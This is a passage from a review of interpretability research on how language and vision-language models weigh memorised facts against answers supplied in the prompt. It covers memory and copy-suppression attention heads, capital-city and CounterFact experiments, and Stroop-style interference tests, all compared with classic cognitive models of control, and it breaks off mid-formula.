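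Among the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4b, Yu and colleagues picked out a "memory head", which favoured the remembered city, and an "in-context head", which favoured the city in the prompt. They then multiplied the memory head's output by various numbers and found, using 200 examples, that −0.7 worked best. A negative number reverses the head's contribution instead of just removing it. On the full set of prompts, this raised the share of answers that used the prompt's city from 26 to 86.2 per cent (the abstract gives 88) and lowered the share that used the remembered city from 43 to 4 per cent.

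That is a large effect for one head, but not all of it concerns the choice between the two cities. Before the change, about 31 per cent of responses named neither city, and most of those just repeated the country's name. Afterwards, only about 10 per cent named neither, and this drop accounts for roughly a third of the gain. The number of responses beginning "The capital of [country] is" also rose from 7,961 to 57,440. The false statement has the same wording, so the intervention may have worked partly by making the model copy the whole sentence.

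Pushing the model towards remembered answers was harder, and strengthening the memory head raised their share only from 43 to 50 per cent. When Yu and colleagues applied the same scaling to CounterFact, a dataset of facts about companies, languages and other subjects, both kinds of answer became less common. The tokens that the head's weights affect most are largely place names, so the head seems to deal with geography rather than with remembered facts in general. The study ranks heads by the difference between two logits, so it does not establish whether this head raises the logit for Warsaw or lowers the one for London.

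### Heads that suppress copying

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, examined the logits of the remembered answer and the prompt's answer separately. They gave GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The prompt's answer was more probable than the remembered one in 96 per cent of cases. Most of the competition between the two answers took place in the later layers, and attention heads contributed more to it than the feedforward networks did.

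Several attention heads in layers 9 and 10 strongly favoured the prompt's answer. Two others, L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10) and L11H10, supplied about 70 per cent of the total contribution towards the remembered answer. When Ortu and colleagues ablated both, the rate of remembered answers fell from 4.13 to 0.65 per cent.

These two heads attend mainly to the false answer in the prompt, Google in this example, and lower its logit. They don't specifically promote Apple, the remembered answer, which benefits only because Google's logit falls. They are therefore the type of head that subtracts 3 from London, and they don't retrieve the fact.

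*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) had already described what L10H7 does in ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers of GPT-2 small predict "love" again because the word has just appeared. L10H7 responds to that prediction by attending to the earlier "love" and lowering the word's logit, which makes "war" more likely. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except this copy suppression, it kept 76.9 per cent of its effect on the model's output across a large sample of web text.

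L10H7 might lower Google's logit because Google is the wrong answer, or because the model is about to copy it. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separated these possibilities by putting the true answer in the prompt and increasing the two heads' attention to it. This should have done little harm if the heads opposed only false answers, but multiplying their attention by 5 brought accuracy below 90 per cent, and multiplying it by 10 brought accuracy below 70 per cent. Three similar heads in Pythia-6.9B also brought accuracy below 70 per cent at the higher setting, and that model's wrong answers were mostly words such as "the" and "also". This is good evidence that the heads suppress copying whether the copied word is true or false.

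Ortu and colleagues found that multiplying the heads' attention to the false answer by 5 raised the rate of remembered answers to about 50 per cent, from 4 per cent in GPT-2 small and 30 per cent in Pythia-6.9B. But Campregher and colleagues point out that in 62.3 per cent of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject's name contains the correct answer, as in "Honda Aviator", so some answers counted as remembered may have come from the name instead.

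With attention multiplied by 10, GPT-2 small gave the true answer to 71 per cent of the prompts that contained such a hint but only 23 per cent of those that didn't. It gave neither answer to 45 per cent of the prompts without a hint. Much of the apparent factual recall was therefore probably copying from elsewhere in the prompt. Pythia-6.9B depended less on hints. Its rate of true answers without them still rose from about 30 to about 40 per cent.

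### Other models and other wordings

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced Ortu and colleagues' main findings in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B, though they had to correct the data first. Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts that each model could recall correctly, but GPT-2 small ranked the true answer first for 5,179 of its 10,000 facts.

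The results were much less clear in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. One head strongly promoted the prompt's answer, while support for the remembered answer was spread over many heads. Dotsinski and colleagues tried switching off that head and, separately, strengthening the two heads that most promoted the remembered answer. These interventions had only a mild effect, raising the share of remembered answers from 15 to 22 per cent. Llama may spread the computation across more heads, or the method may be missing something. About half of the final logit for each answer appeared only in the last layer, which the researchers could not explain.

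Wording had a larger effect than the heads did in Llama. In the original prompts, the false statement and the unfinished sentence are almost identical, which invites copying. When Dotsinski and colleagues turned the second sentence into a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), the rate of remembered answers in GPT-2 small rose from 5 to 50 per cent, about as much as strengthening L10H7 and L11H10 had achieved. The two sets of prompts were not identical, so this comparison is approximate. Combining the question with the stronger heads left only 175 of 4,329 prompts with the false answer, but about 1,400 then got neither answer. (Their paper calls this intervention "ablation", although it strengthens the heads.)

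Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the capital-city experiment with 31 models and several ways of asking, and found even greater sensitivity to wording in some recent models. Qwen3-14B never preferred the remembered capital when the question had the form used in 2023. When the researchers kept the same false statement but replaced the question after it with an unfinished sentence starting "Of course, the capital of", the model preferred the remembered capital 95 per cent of the time.

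They also inserted "not" into the false statement, as in "The capital of Poland is not London". This made little difference to how often Pythia-160M answered "London", but it reduced the rate by 42 percentage points in Pythia-12B. The small model seems to repeat the city because the prompt mentions it, regardless of the sentence's meaning, while the larger one makes at least some use of that meaning.

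Sensitivity to wording is compatible with two separate sources of support. In the 1990 network, too, the same stimulus leads to different responses depending on which task demand unit is on. But because of this sensitivity, a result from one form of prompt is a poor guide to which source is stronger in a model overall.

### Comparing heads with the 1990 pathways

Each pathway in the 1990 network carries one kind of information, colours or words, on every trial. The attention heads are less consistent. Campregher and colleagues found that head L24H5 in Pythia-6.9B favours the prompt's answer when the answers are places and the remembered answer when they are languages. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) identified four heads in Gemma-2b whose removal made a false capital more probable when the prompt stated it in one sentence. When a whole paragraph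 supported the false claim, removing two of those heads made the false capital less probable.

Li and colleagues also show mathematically how a single head can serve both memory and copying. Their example is a transformer with two layers and one head in each. It learns some facts, and it also learns to repeat whatever came after an earlier occurrence of the current token. In a prompt where both apply, the second head attends both to the subject of the fact and to the token it could copy. Let $C_1$ be its attention score for the token to copy and $C_2$ its score for the subject. Let $C_3$ and $C_4$ be the amounts by which attending to each raises the logit of the corresponding answer. The softmax turns attention scores into shares by exponentiating them, so the remembered answer wins if

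$$e^{C_2} C_4 > e^{C_1} C_3$$

If $C_1$ is 2, $C_2$ is 1 and $C_3$ is 1, the copying side totals 7.4. The remembered answer totals 5.4 when $C_4$ is 2, so it loses, and 8.2 when $C_4$ is 3, so it wins. The outcome depends on relative strength, as it does in the Stroop network, but both sources of support pass through the same head, so ablating that head would remove both. Someone looking for two competing heads would find only one, although the support for each answer starts from a different token and uses different weights.

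The evidence about training frequency is closer to the 1990 model, though weaker. Cohen and colleagues set the frequencies themselves and saw the word pathway strengthen as a result. Yu and colleagues found a correlation in text that other people had assembled, and common countries differ from rare ones in other ways too. The frequency effect disappeared when they reversed the memory head, which might mean that frequency works through that head. But remembered answers had fallen to 4 per cent by then, so there was little variation left for frequency to explain.

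The correlation also doesn't hold for every model. Fouilhé and colleagues found a clear frequency effect in 17 of their 31 models and none in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. They suggest that models trained on enormous amounts of text may store even rare facts well, or that their measure of frequency, which comes from general word counts, doesn't match the models' actual training data. A simpler explanation may be the form of question used for this test, with which those two models chose the remembered capital in only 0 and 2 per cent of cases, too rarely for a frequency effect to have much chance of appearing. These results don't show how training determines the strength of the suppressing heads, which act on many kinds of copied words.

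The greatest difference is that an experimenter can change one pathway in the 1990 model alone, whereas changing one transformer head can alter others, because heads in later layers take input from earlier ones. McDougall and colleagues report that when they ablate L10H7, L11H10 often suppresses the copied word instead, because the word is still there to suppress.

Suppression also depends on copying. In one of their tests, GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence in which Mary gives something to John. Three heads copy the name "John" to the output, and L10H7 and L11H10 partly suppress it. When the researchers ablated the three copying heads, the suppressing heads had less to suppress, and this reduced suppression accounted for 39 per cent of the compensation by later heads. The influence goes only from earlier layers to later ones, so it isn't the mutual inhibition of the 2001 model.

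The effects of ablating individual heads can also fail to add up. Li and colleagues gave Gemma-2b a paragraph supporting a false capital, which left the true capital with a probability of 0.03. Ablating the most influential head raised this to 0.12, and ablating the top three raised it to 0.24. Ablating the top ten raised it only to 0.14, although ablating each of the ten alone had increased the probability.

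### Two sources, but not two heads

In GPT-2 small, the heads that favour the prompt's answer copy it to the output. L10H7 and L11H10 oppose this copying rather than supply the remembered answer, so their effect depends on there being something to copy. These experiments therefore don't support a simple competition between a memory head and a context head.

The better evidence for a second source comes from strengthening these heads. The intervention directly changes only how much two heads attend to the false answer, yet GPT-2 small then gave the true answer in 23 per cent of prompts without a hint. The rate before the intervention can't have been above 11 per cent, given how few true answers there were in the whole set. Neither the subject's name nor the false statement contains the true answer in these prompts, so the support for it must come from what the model learned in training, and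 suppressing the copied answer revealed it.

The source of this support is less certain. Ortu and colleagues traced it to the position of the subject, such as "iPhone", in the early layers of GPT-2 small. Dotsinski and colleagues did not find the same pattern in Pythia-6.9B, and they suspect the pattern in GPT-2 small largely reflects subjects whose names contain the answer.

At least some of these prompts, then, satisfy most of the working definition of literal conflict. Two sources support incompatible answers, both are active while the model computes one token, and each affects the probabilities. Researchers can also weaken copying while leaving much of the support for the remembered answer in place. They have not shown as cleanly that they can weaken that support while leaving copying in place, because reversing the memory head in Pythia-1.4b changed the form of the whole response as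 well as the city. The case for conflict is therefore reasonable but incomplete, and the two sources may be spread over many heads or share some of them.

It also sets a learned tendency to recall against a learned tendency to copy, with no instruction to choose between them. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) adds such an instruction by telling models to answer either from the context or from prior knowledge. In each model studied, a single direction in the activations of one layer encodes which source the model follows. The researchers found this direction in a fine-tuned model, but changing activity along it also shifted the balance between context and prior knowledge in versions of the same model without that fine-tuning. The direction resembles a task demand unit more than a pathway, because it affects which source the model uses without favouring any particular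 answer.

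## Stroop tests of language and vision-language models

The experiments on capital cities set a remembered answer against one in the prompt, but they had no baseline like the row of Xs in the Stroop task. They did not measure how probable the prompt's answer would have been without a competing memory. Wang's experiment with redefined words includes that baseline, so it can detect interference even when a model answers correctly.

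### Interference behind a correct answer

For a prompt $x$, such as the one that defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a related word, Wang's score is the log-probability margin between the instructed answer and the familiar one, "hospital":

$$S(x) = \ln P(\text{instructed} \mid x) - \ln P(\text{familiar} \mid x)$$

In Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, the 3,000 to 1 lead of "forest" corresponds to a margin of 8.03. When a neutral word replaces "doctor", the average margin across six such words is 16.64, or about 17 million to 1. Interference is the difference between the two margins, 8.61, so the familiar meaning of "doctor" cuts the odds in favour of "forest" by a factor of about 5,500.

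The question is slightly odd, because if "doctor" means "forest" then "tree" would be a better related word than "forest" itself. But the neutral prompts are odd in the same way, so the oddity can't easily explain the difference.

The full set contains 176 words. Eighty are paired with their antonyms ("small" means "big"), 36 are paired with arbitrary words ("doctor" with "forest"), 30 have a second established meaning ("jaguar" as a car), and 30 are technical terms ("thread" as a process). Each appears in four wordings, including a glossary entry and the rule of a game. Wang tested 11 versions of Qwen2.5, Gemma 2, OLMo and Mistral from 2023 and 2024, with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

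Average interference was positive in all 11 models, ranging from 1.31 to 2.71. Interference of this size lowers the odds by a factor of between 4 and 15, so the "doctor" example is far stronger than usual. Not every prompt showed the effect; in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, 61 per cent did. Larger models and instruction-tuned models showed somewhat less interference after controlling for other differences between models.

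To test whether stronger habits interfere more, Wang measured the strength of each familiar association with a prompt that contained no definition, such as "a word related to doctor is". Interference tended to be greater when "hospital" was more probable relative to "forest" after this prompt. Each additional unit of difference in log-probability was associated with about 0.11 more interference, after adjustments for word frequency, prompt wording, model size and several other factors. This slope is shallow, since a difference 10 units larger would cut the odds only by a further factor of three. The effect has the same direction as in the 1990 network, but like the link between training frequency and remembered capitals, it is only a correlation.

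The relationship held for arbitrary pairs, second meanings and technical terms, with slopes between 0.15 and 0.20. For antonyms the slope was 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and average interference was also lowest, at 1.16 compared with 3.97 for arbitrary pairs. The antonym prompts ask for "a synonym of" the word, while the others ask for "a word related to" it, and Wang acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of this wording from that of the antonyms. These weaker effects may also arise because opposites are closely associated with each other. The familiar meaning of "small" may support "big" as well as "tiny", and so partly support the instructed answer.

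### Restoring the instructed answer

The margin can shrink because the familiar answer gains support or because the instructed answer loses it. Wang examined this with activation patching, which copies internal activations from one run of a model into another. The run being patched used an antonym prompt, such as "In this game, small means big" followed by a request for a synonym of "small". The copied activations came from the matching neutral prompt, which replaced "small" with a weakly associated word.

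Wang copied vectors from the residual stream at three positions: "small" in the definition, "big" in the definition, and "small" in the question. If $M$ is the logit of the instructed answer minus that of the familiar one, the recovery is

$$R = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{conflict}}}{M_{\text{neutral}} - M_{\text{conflict}}}$$

A recovery of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it restored the whole margin lost to interference.

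Copying all three vectors gave an average recovery of 0.92 to 1.06 in five models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. Copying only the two for "small", in the same layer, gave 0.59 to 0.89. Much of this is unsurprising because the two prompts differ only in those words, so copying their activations early in the network is almost the same as changing the words themselves. The vector for "big" is more interesting because the word is the same in both prompts, so its vector differs only because of the context.

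In a further test, Wang kept the correct patches for "small" but took the vector at the position of "big" from a different item. Recovery fell in all 142 cases, and on average it was negative in every model, which means that the patch left the instructed answer worse off than no patch at all. The average changes in the two logits for Gemma-2-2B show why:

| Source of the vector for "big" | Instructed answer | Familiar answer | Margin |
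|---|---|---|---|
| Same item | +0.17 | −3.72 | +3.89 |
| Different item | −8.04 | −6.02 | −2.03 |

Both patches lower the logit of the familiar answer. The patch that fails lowers it more, but fails because it lowers the logit of the instructed answer even further. Lowering the logit of a habitual answer therefore does not necessarily help the instructed one. In the capital-city experiments, too, the difference between the two logits did not show which one had changed.

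Wang points out a weakness in the test. The other item usually defines its word as something other than "big", so the vector taken from it may simply carry the wrong answer. A fairer comparison would use a vector from an item with the same instructed answer.

Even so, the logits come closer than the capital-city results to what the working definition of literal conflict requires. In four of the five models, the full patch from the same item lowered the familiar answer's logit by more than 3 units and changed the instructed answer's by less than 2. Replacing the vector for "big" then lowered the instructed answer's logit by a further 6.3 to 15.1 units across the five models, but the familiar answer's by only 2.1 to 2.7. So support for either answer can change while support for the other changes much less. However, Wang separates positions in the prompt, and the same attention heads could still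 carry both kinds of support. The experiment also covers only antonyms, and only items that had already shown interference.

### Why a wrong colour name is hard to interpret

Most Stroop tests of language models measure accuracy, and a wrong answer on an incongruent trial can have several causes. The word may interfere with a model that is trying to name the colour (in the sense that its instructions have some effect on the output). The model may have misunderstood the task and be reading the word. It may be poor at recognising colours, or, when the stimulus is a long list, it may lose its place. These causes lead to different patterns across conditions:

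| Cause of the errors | Congruent word | Colour with no competing word | Incongruent word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference | Accurate | Accurate | Less accurate, often names the word |
| Reading instead of colour naming | Accurate | Fails to name the colour | Names the word |
| Weak colour perception | Accurate if the word helps | Inaccurate | Inaccurate |
| Losing the place in a list | Worse as the list grows | Worse as the list grows | Worse as the list grows |

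A model can get congruent trials right by reading the word, so these trials provide little information. The neutral condition is much more useful, but some experiments don't include it.

### Colour labels and letter strings

In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open-weight models text versions of 13 psychological tasks. Their Stroop task gives the ink colour as a written label, so it doesn't involve colour perception. The model has to name the label while ignoring the word.

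The models' accuracy fell from 92.6 per cent on congruent trials to 55.5 per cent on incongruent ones. For 521 people in an earlier study, it fell from 97.6 to 92.5 per cent. On incongruent trials, the models answered with the word itself 37.6 per cent of the time, compared with 4.2 per cent for people. Such answers made up about five in six of the models' errors, so random guessing isn't the main explanation.

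The models may be reading the word by mistake. Hou and colleagues checked whether each model did better than chance on congruent trials, and 51 of the 54 did, but they note that a model can pass this check by reading the word. Their task has no neutral condition. An average of 55.5 per cent could mean that most models show moderate interference, or that some name the label reliably while others mostly read the word.

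The larger models did much better. The nine with at least 27 billion parameters gave word responses at an average rate 8.9 percentage points above the human rate, and only four of them exceeded it. Conflict increased their error rate by 4.3 points more than it increased people's, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The trend across all the models was not statistically reliable, so it is too early to conclude that interference declines steadily with size.

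The comparison with people is also inexact because the human participants saw real ink colours and had to answer quickly, whereas the models received text labels and had no time limit. Nobody gave the text version to people, so some of the gap may come from the difference in materials.

Misunderstanding is a bigger concern in text versions of the flanker task. In Hou and colleagues' version, a model must report the direction of the central arrow in a row. Only 18 of the 54 models beat chance when all the arrows pointed the same way. Averaged over all 54, the drop in accuracy from conflict was not reliably different from the drop in humans, but in those 18 it was 32 percentage points greater. A model that guesses on every trial shows no difference between conditions, so including such models can hide interference in the others.

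de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, used letters instead of arrows. X and C call for one response and B and V for another, so XXCXX is congruent and BBCBB is incongruent. They tested six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on 32 strings in 30 prompt variations each. Accuracy was almost perfect on congruent strings and between about 40 and 60 per cent on incongruent ones.

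Guessing between two responses would produce roughly that accuracy. If the outer letters had completely determined the response, accuracy would have been close to zero. De Langis and colleagues accept that the models may have trouble with the idea of a centre. Tokenization could add to the difficulty, since one token may contain several letters and the middle one may be hard to pick out. Asking the models to name the middle letter, with no response rule to apply, would help test whether they can identify it.

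De Langis and colleagues also found that even when a model answered correctly, the correct response tended to be less probable on incongruent strings. This resembles the hidden interference in Wang's experiment, although doubt about which letter was in the middle would also lower that probability.

### Coloured words in images

Vision-language models accept images as well as text, so researchers can test them with words in coloured ink. For *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) made 100 images by printing ten colour words in each of ten ink colours. Ten of the images are congruent and 90 are incongruent.

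The researchers first tested CLIP and SigLIP-2, which do not generate text. These models turn an image into one vector and a caption into another, then score the match by how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. The researchers compared each image with ten captions, such as "The text is written in red color", and took the best match as the model's answer. On incongruent images, CLIP identified the ink colour correctly 20 per cent of the time and SigLIP-2 5.6 per cent. When the captions were about the word instead, the figures were 97.8 and 100 per cent.

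CLIP does register colour. As Teker and colleagues reduced the contrast between letters and background, colour-based answers to incongruent images rose from 12 to 32 per cent, and reached 100 per cent once the letters were invisible. When scrambled words such as GRIV replaced the colour words, 78 per cent of answers matched the ink colour.

Another of their controls makes the result look less like the human Stroop effect. They printed the nonsense word "zarp" in every colour and added it to the list of possible colours, and CLIP chose "zarp" every time. It apparently picks whichever caption contains the letters in the image, whether or not they spell the name of a colour.

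CLIP also has no equivalent of an instruction. In the 1990 network, the task demand unit can make the ink colour more influential. A caption about ink can't do this in CLIP, because CLIP computes the image vector without using the captions. The word and the colour do compete to determine the best match, but when CLIP fails to report the ink, habit isn't overriding an instruction.

Some evidence suggests that the competition is unequal from the start. Teker and colleagues estimated the change in the image vector when one word replaces another and when one ink colour replaces another. The changes for words were about twice as long on average (6.36 compared with 2.99), and those for colours were hard to tell apart. They also tested whether adding a change, such as the one from RED to BLUE, made the image match captions about BLUE better than captions about RED. This worked for every pair of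 words but for only 37 per cent of pairs of ink colours.

This resembles the difference in strength between the word and colour pathways of the 1990 network, although nobody designed CLIP to have it. But Teker and colleagues note that the method may underestimate colour information that is spread more widely, because it looks for parts of the vector that respond consistently to a colour. They made these edits only in CLIP, so the results don't directly explain what happens in models that answer questions.

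They asked six older models, including BLIP-2, Kosmos-2 and LLaVA, "What color is the word in this image?" Kosmos-2 never named the ink color of an incongruent word, while InstructBLIP did so for 29 per cent of the images and LLaVA for 54 per cent. BLIP-2 mentioned both the word and the ink color in 31 per cent of its answers. The researchers intended the question to be ambiguous, since "the color of the word" BLUE could mean blue. Some of these answers may therefore reflect reasonable readings of the question rather than failures to follow it.

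The sixth model, Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, shows how much the wording can matter. Teker and colleagues tried nine different prompts with the same images, and accuracy ranged from 24 to 97 per cent. Five of the nine give an idea of the spread:

| Main part of the prompt | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| "What is the color of the letters in this picture?" | 97 |
| "Identify only the color of the ink used in the image." | 88 |
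| "name the color of the ink, not the written word" | 45 |
| "State the ink color of the letters." | 37 |
| "Ink color only" | 24 |

These figures seem to cover all 100 images, so accuracy on the incongruent ones alone would be slightly lower. Even so, a model that names nearly every colour with one prompt must be able to recognise the colours, so weak perception can't explain why it fails on the same images with another prompt. Since the word interferes so little when the best prompt is used, the poor results with the others probably depend on how the model interprets the request, how strongly the request favours colour, or both.

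In a separate comparison on the incongruent images, a prompt that told the model to ignore the written word gave 31.1 per cent accuracy, while a shorter prompt that asked for the ink colour gave 60.0 per cent. Teker and colleagues suggest that mentioning the word may draw attention to it. That is possible, but the two prompts also differ in length and phrasing, and a prompt that doesn't mention the written word has the lowest score in the table. The comparison shows that an explicit instruction to ignore something can fail to help, but it doesn't show that the instruction caused the lower accuracy.

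A change of wording could make the model favour colour more or less strongly, like a change in the strength of the 1990 network's colour-naming unit. It could also lead the model to perform a different task, as if the experimenter had switched on the word-reading unit instead. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Psychophysics*, tested 108 models, including GPT-4o and open models with up to 110 billion parameters. Their Stroop task had 42 congruent and 42 incongruent images, each with two possible answers. The models were reliably less accurate on the incongruent images.

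Luo and colleagues also tested the component skills separately, with plain coloured squares, single words, and neutral words such as "car" in place of "red". Accuracy on these controls averaged 85 per cent, which they describe as at or near ceiling, but some models may still have had trouble with the basic skills. Comparing only models that passed every relevant control would give stronger evidence of interference.

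A later version of the paper extends the tests to other conflicts between text and image, such as a picture of a backpack with the label "umbrella". In its results by task, average accuracy in ordinary colour naming is 96.8 per cent on congruent images and 93.1 per cent on incongruent ones, a difference that is not statistically reliable. These averages are well above the overall ones in the same version, so they may come from a stronger group of models. Of 43 models, 37 were about equally accurate at reporting the word and the colour. Most of Teker and colleagues' models, by contrast, showed a strong preference for words, which suggests that the preference depends on the models and questions chosen.

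Models still had difficulty with a harder version of the task, called Stroop Squared. The two answer options are coloured words, and the model has to choose the one whose meaning matches the ink colour of the target. If the target is the word RED in blue ink, the correct option is the word BLUE, whatever colour it appears in. Average accuracy was 59 per cent when all the features agreed and 37 per cent when they conflicted.

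Guessing would give 50 per cent, so something must have pulled the models below that, towards the wrong option. Irrelevant features may have interfered. But a model that consistently followed a simpler rule, such as matching the target's word to the option's word, would also do well when the features agreed and badly when they didn't. Luo and colleagues treat the below-chance accuracy as strong evidence of genuine conflict processing, which is a stronger conclusion than the accuracy figures support.

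They also compare a model's size with the time a person has to respond. In the standard tasks, medium-sized models did well on congruent images and badly on incongruent ones, while the largest did well on both. People's performance changes similarly when an experimenter gives them more time to respond. But processing time varies within one person doing a task, whereas models of different sizes are different networks and often have different training, so the similarity doesn't show that a large model goes through the stages a person does.

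### Long lists of coloured words

Stroop tests that use lists of words also require a model to keep track of its position in the list. In *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* (2025; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026), Patel, Wang and Fan reported that leading language models failed at the colour Stroop task as the list grew longer.

The researchers gave GPT and Claude models lists of 5, 10, 20 or 40 words and asked them both to name the colours and to read the words, according to TechRadar. The models did worse at naming colours on incongruent lists than on congruent or neutral ones, while their reading stayed fairly accurate. People name about 95 per cent of the colours correctly.

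Suppose a model skips the tenth word in a list of 40 but names every other colour correctly. If the researcher marks the answers by position, the first nine are right and all the later ones are one place out. With five equally common colours, about six of the later answers would still match by chance, so a single omission would reduce accuracy to about 15 out of 40, or 38 per cent, without any interference.

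The neutral lists help with this problem because a model has to keep its place in them too, and it can't get the colours right by reading. The fairest measure of interference is therefore the gap between neutral and incongruent lists of the same length. A decline that also appears in neutral lists reflects the general difficulty of long lists. The models could also read the words fairly accurately, which is further evidence that they hadn't simply lost their place, although a written word may be easier to keep track of than a patch of colour.

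On 10 January 2025, Patel and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an image of ten incongruent words with no instructions. PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test* reports that the model identified the Stroop task and listed the words with their colours, but got only seven of the ten right. The model evidently had information about what the test was, but this example doesn't show how well it could follow an instruction to name the colours, because the prompt contained none. Ten words are also too few to say much about the cause of the three errors. Patel and colleagues conclude more broadly from their results that transformers lack executive control of attention, but that claim needs more support than low accuracy on long lists.

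Developers have since replaced the models in all these experiments, and newer ones may name every colour correctly. If so, accuracy would no longer show whether the word interferes. In *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, Hu (2025) tested 13 models for adjustment between Stroop trials, and the only one that didn't show it had probably reached ceiling accuracy. If researchers compared incongruent words with neutral ones, as Wang did, they could use the probability a model gives the correct colour in place of human response times, even when the model is always right.

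## Whether transformers detect conflict and adjust to it

In people, an incongruent trial causes less interference when it follows another incongruent trial. The 2001 model explains this with a monitor that detects conflict and strengthens control. If transformers showed the same pattern, and nothing simpler explained it, that would be some evidence that they detect the conflict within them.

### Two coloured words in one image

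Hu looked for this pattern in 13 open vision-language models from the Gemma, InternVL, Molmo and Qwen families. Each image shows two coloured words, side by side or one above the other, and the instructions ask for both ink colours in order. For RED in yellow ink followed by GREEN in blue ink, the correct answer is "yellow blue". Hu recorded the log-probability each model assigned to the correct second colour. When the second word was incongruent, 12 of the 13 models did better on average if the first word was incongruent too.

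The exception, Qwen2.5 VL 72B, showed the opposite pattern, which Hu attributes to its perfect accuracy. But the 32B model from the same family also made no errors and did show the effect, so perfect accuracy can't be the whole explanation.

The two words never share a colour, as ink or text, so repeated colours can't produce the advantage as they can in some experiments with people. Pairings learned during the experiment can't produce it either, because each image is a separate prompt and the weights stay fixed. The second word also doesn't have fewer distractors after an incongruent word, since two incongruent words involve four colours and a congruent word followed by an incongruent one involves only three.

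However, the model receives the whole image, including both words, before it writes the first colour, so only the answers come in sequence. In the experiments with people, each trial ends before the next stimulus appears. Two incongruent words might affect each other just because they are in the same image. Hu measured only the second answer. Another check would be whether the second word's congruence changes the first answer, since that effect could not be an adjustment to earlier conflict.

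Hu cautions that conflict may help a model understand what the task requires. The model's first answer could provide this help. Answering "red" to RED in red ink is consistent with both reading and colour naming, but answering "yellow" to RED in yellow ink is consistent only with colour naming. After an incongruent first word, the model's output therefore contains an unambiguous example of the rule, which it can follow on the second word without measuring any competition. A row of Xs in yellow ink would help to test this, because it also makes "yellow" an example of colour naming but has no competing word. If the Xs helped the second answer as much as an incongruent word does, clarification would be enough to explain the effect.

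### Switching off the conflict-related features

Hu then examined one of the models, InternVL 3.5 4B, using transcoders. These are auxiliary networks that re-express what a layer's feedforward network does as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The available transcoders came from Qwen 3 4B, the text-only model that InternVL 3.5 4B is based on, so they may not fit InternVL's altered weights exactly.

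To find features related to conflict, Hu averaged each feature's activation over images with two incongruent words and subtracted its average over images where only the second word was incongruent. Hu then grouped features that tended to be active at the same positions in the prompt. One group, in layers 24 and 25, was more active when both words were incongruent.

In the 1999 human brain-imaging study, this pattern would have suggested that a region exerts control rather than detects conflict. But the test is less clear in a transformer with both words in its context, because the group might be responding to the first word's conflict or to the presence of a fourth colour.

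Hu ablated the group by setting its features to zero. Errors on congruent second words hardly changed, but errors on incongruent ones rose steeply:

| First word | Errors before ablation | Errors after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Congruent | 17.5% | 59.2% |
| Incongruent | 2.5% | 20.8% |
| Difference | 15.0 points | 38.4 points |
| Difference in log-odds | 2.1 | 1.7 |

The advantage after an incongruent first word remains after ablation. It more than doubles in percentage points, but percentage points can mislead when one of the error rates starts close to zero. The log-odds of an error, the natural logarithm of the error rate divided by the rate of correct answers, avoids this problem. Before ablation, it is ln(0.175/0.825) = −1.55 after a congruent word and ln(0.025/0.975) = −3.66 after an incongruent one, a difference of 2.1. After ablation, the difference is 1.7. The 2.5 per cent error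 rate after an incongruent word before ablation corresponds to only nine errors if it covers the 360 images of one arrangement, so the decrease from 2.1 to 1.7 could easily be due to chance.

Hu reports the same results as a 3.38-fold increase in errors after a congruent word and an 8.33-fold increase after an incongruent one. The two ratios aren't comparable, because an 8.33-fold increase from 17.5 per cent would give an error rate of 146 per cent. They therefore don't show that the ablation is much more damaging after conflict.

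If the group were the monitor responsible for the adjustment, ablating it should leave interference intact and remove the advantage after conflict. The ablation had almost the opposite effect. Another monitor might have compensated for the loss, but then the experiment would provide no evidence that this group is a monitor.

A controller fits better, because a model without something to strengthen colour naming should still get congruent words right but often fail on incongruent ones. Yet if conflict in the first word gave an advantage by making this group more active, removing the group should also have removed the advantage. So either conflict acts on control elsewhere in the network, or the advantage has a different source, such as the example set by the first answer.

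The group may also help with the task in general. Its features are active in many contexts and have no clear interpretation, so Hu suggests that they serve general functions. After the ablation, the model sometimes repeated "ink" instead of giving the second colour, which it had never done before. "Ink" is neither the written word nor the colour, so this error looks more like losing track of the instructions than like a habit overriding them. The ablation spared performance on congruent words, but this is weak evidence against this reading, because the model can probably tolerate a good deal of disruption when the word and the ink support the same answer. Hu reports no comparison with ablating other equally active features from the same layers, which would show how much of the damage is specific to this group.

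### A conflict score for two encoded answers

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) measured conflict while models wrote out their reasoning, as part of a test of one proposed indicator of consciousness. They don't claim that meeting it would make a model conscious. They call the competing representations "beliefs", meaning that these representations guide the output, whether or not the model treats their content as true. "Encoded answers" is a more neutral name.

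A typical prompt states that the capital of France is New York and then asks for the capital. To find out whether a vector from the model's reasoning encodes "Paris", the researchers insert it into a separate run of the model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". They repeat this at several layers of the second run and count "Paris" as encoded if any of the resulting texts mentions it. For position $i$ in the original reasoning, $\phi(i,b)$ is the share of layers that encode answer $b$. The conflict between two answers at that position is

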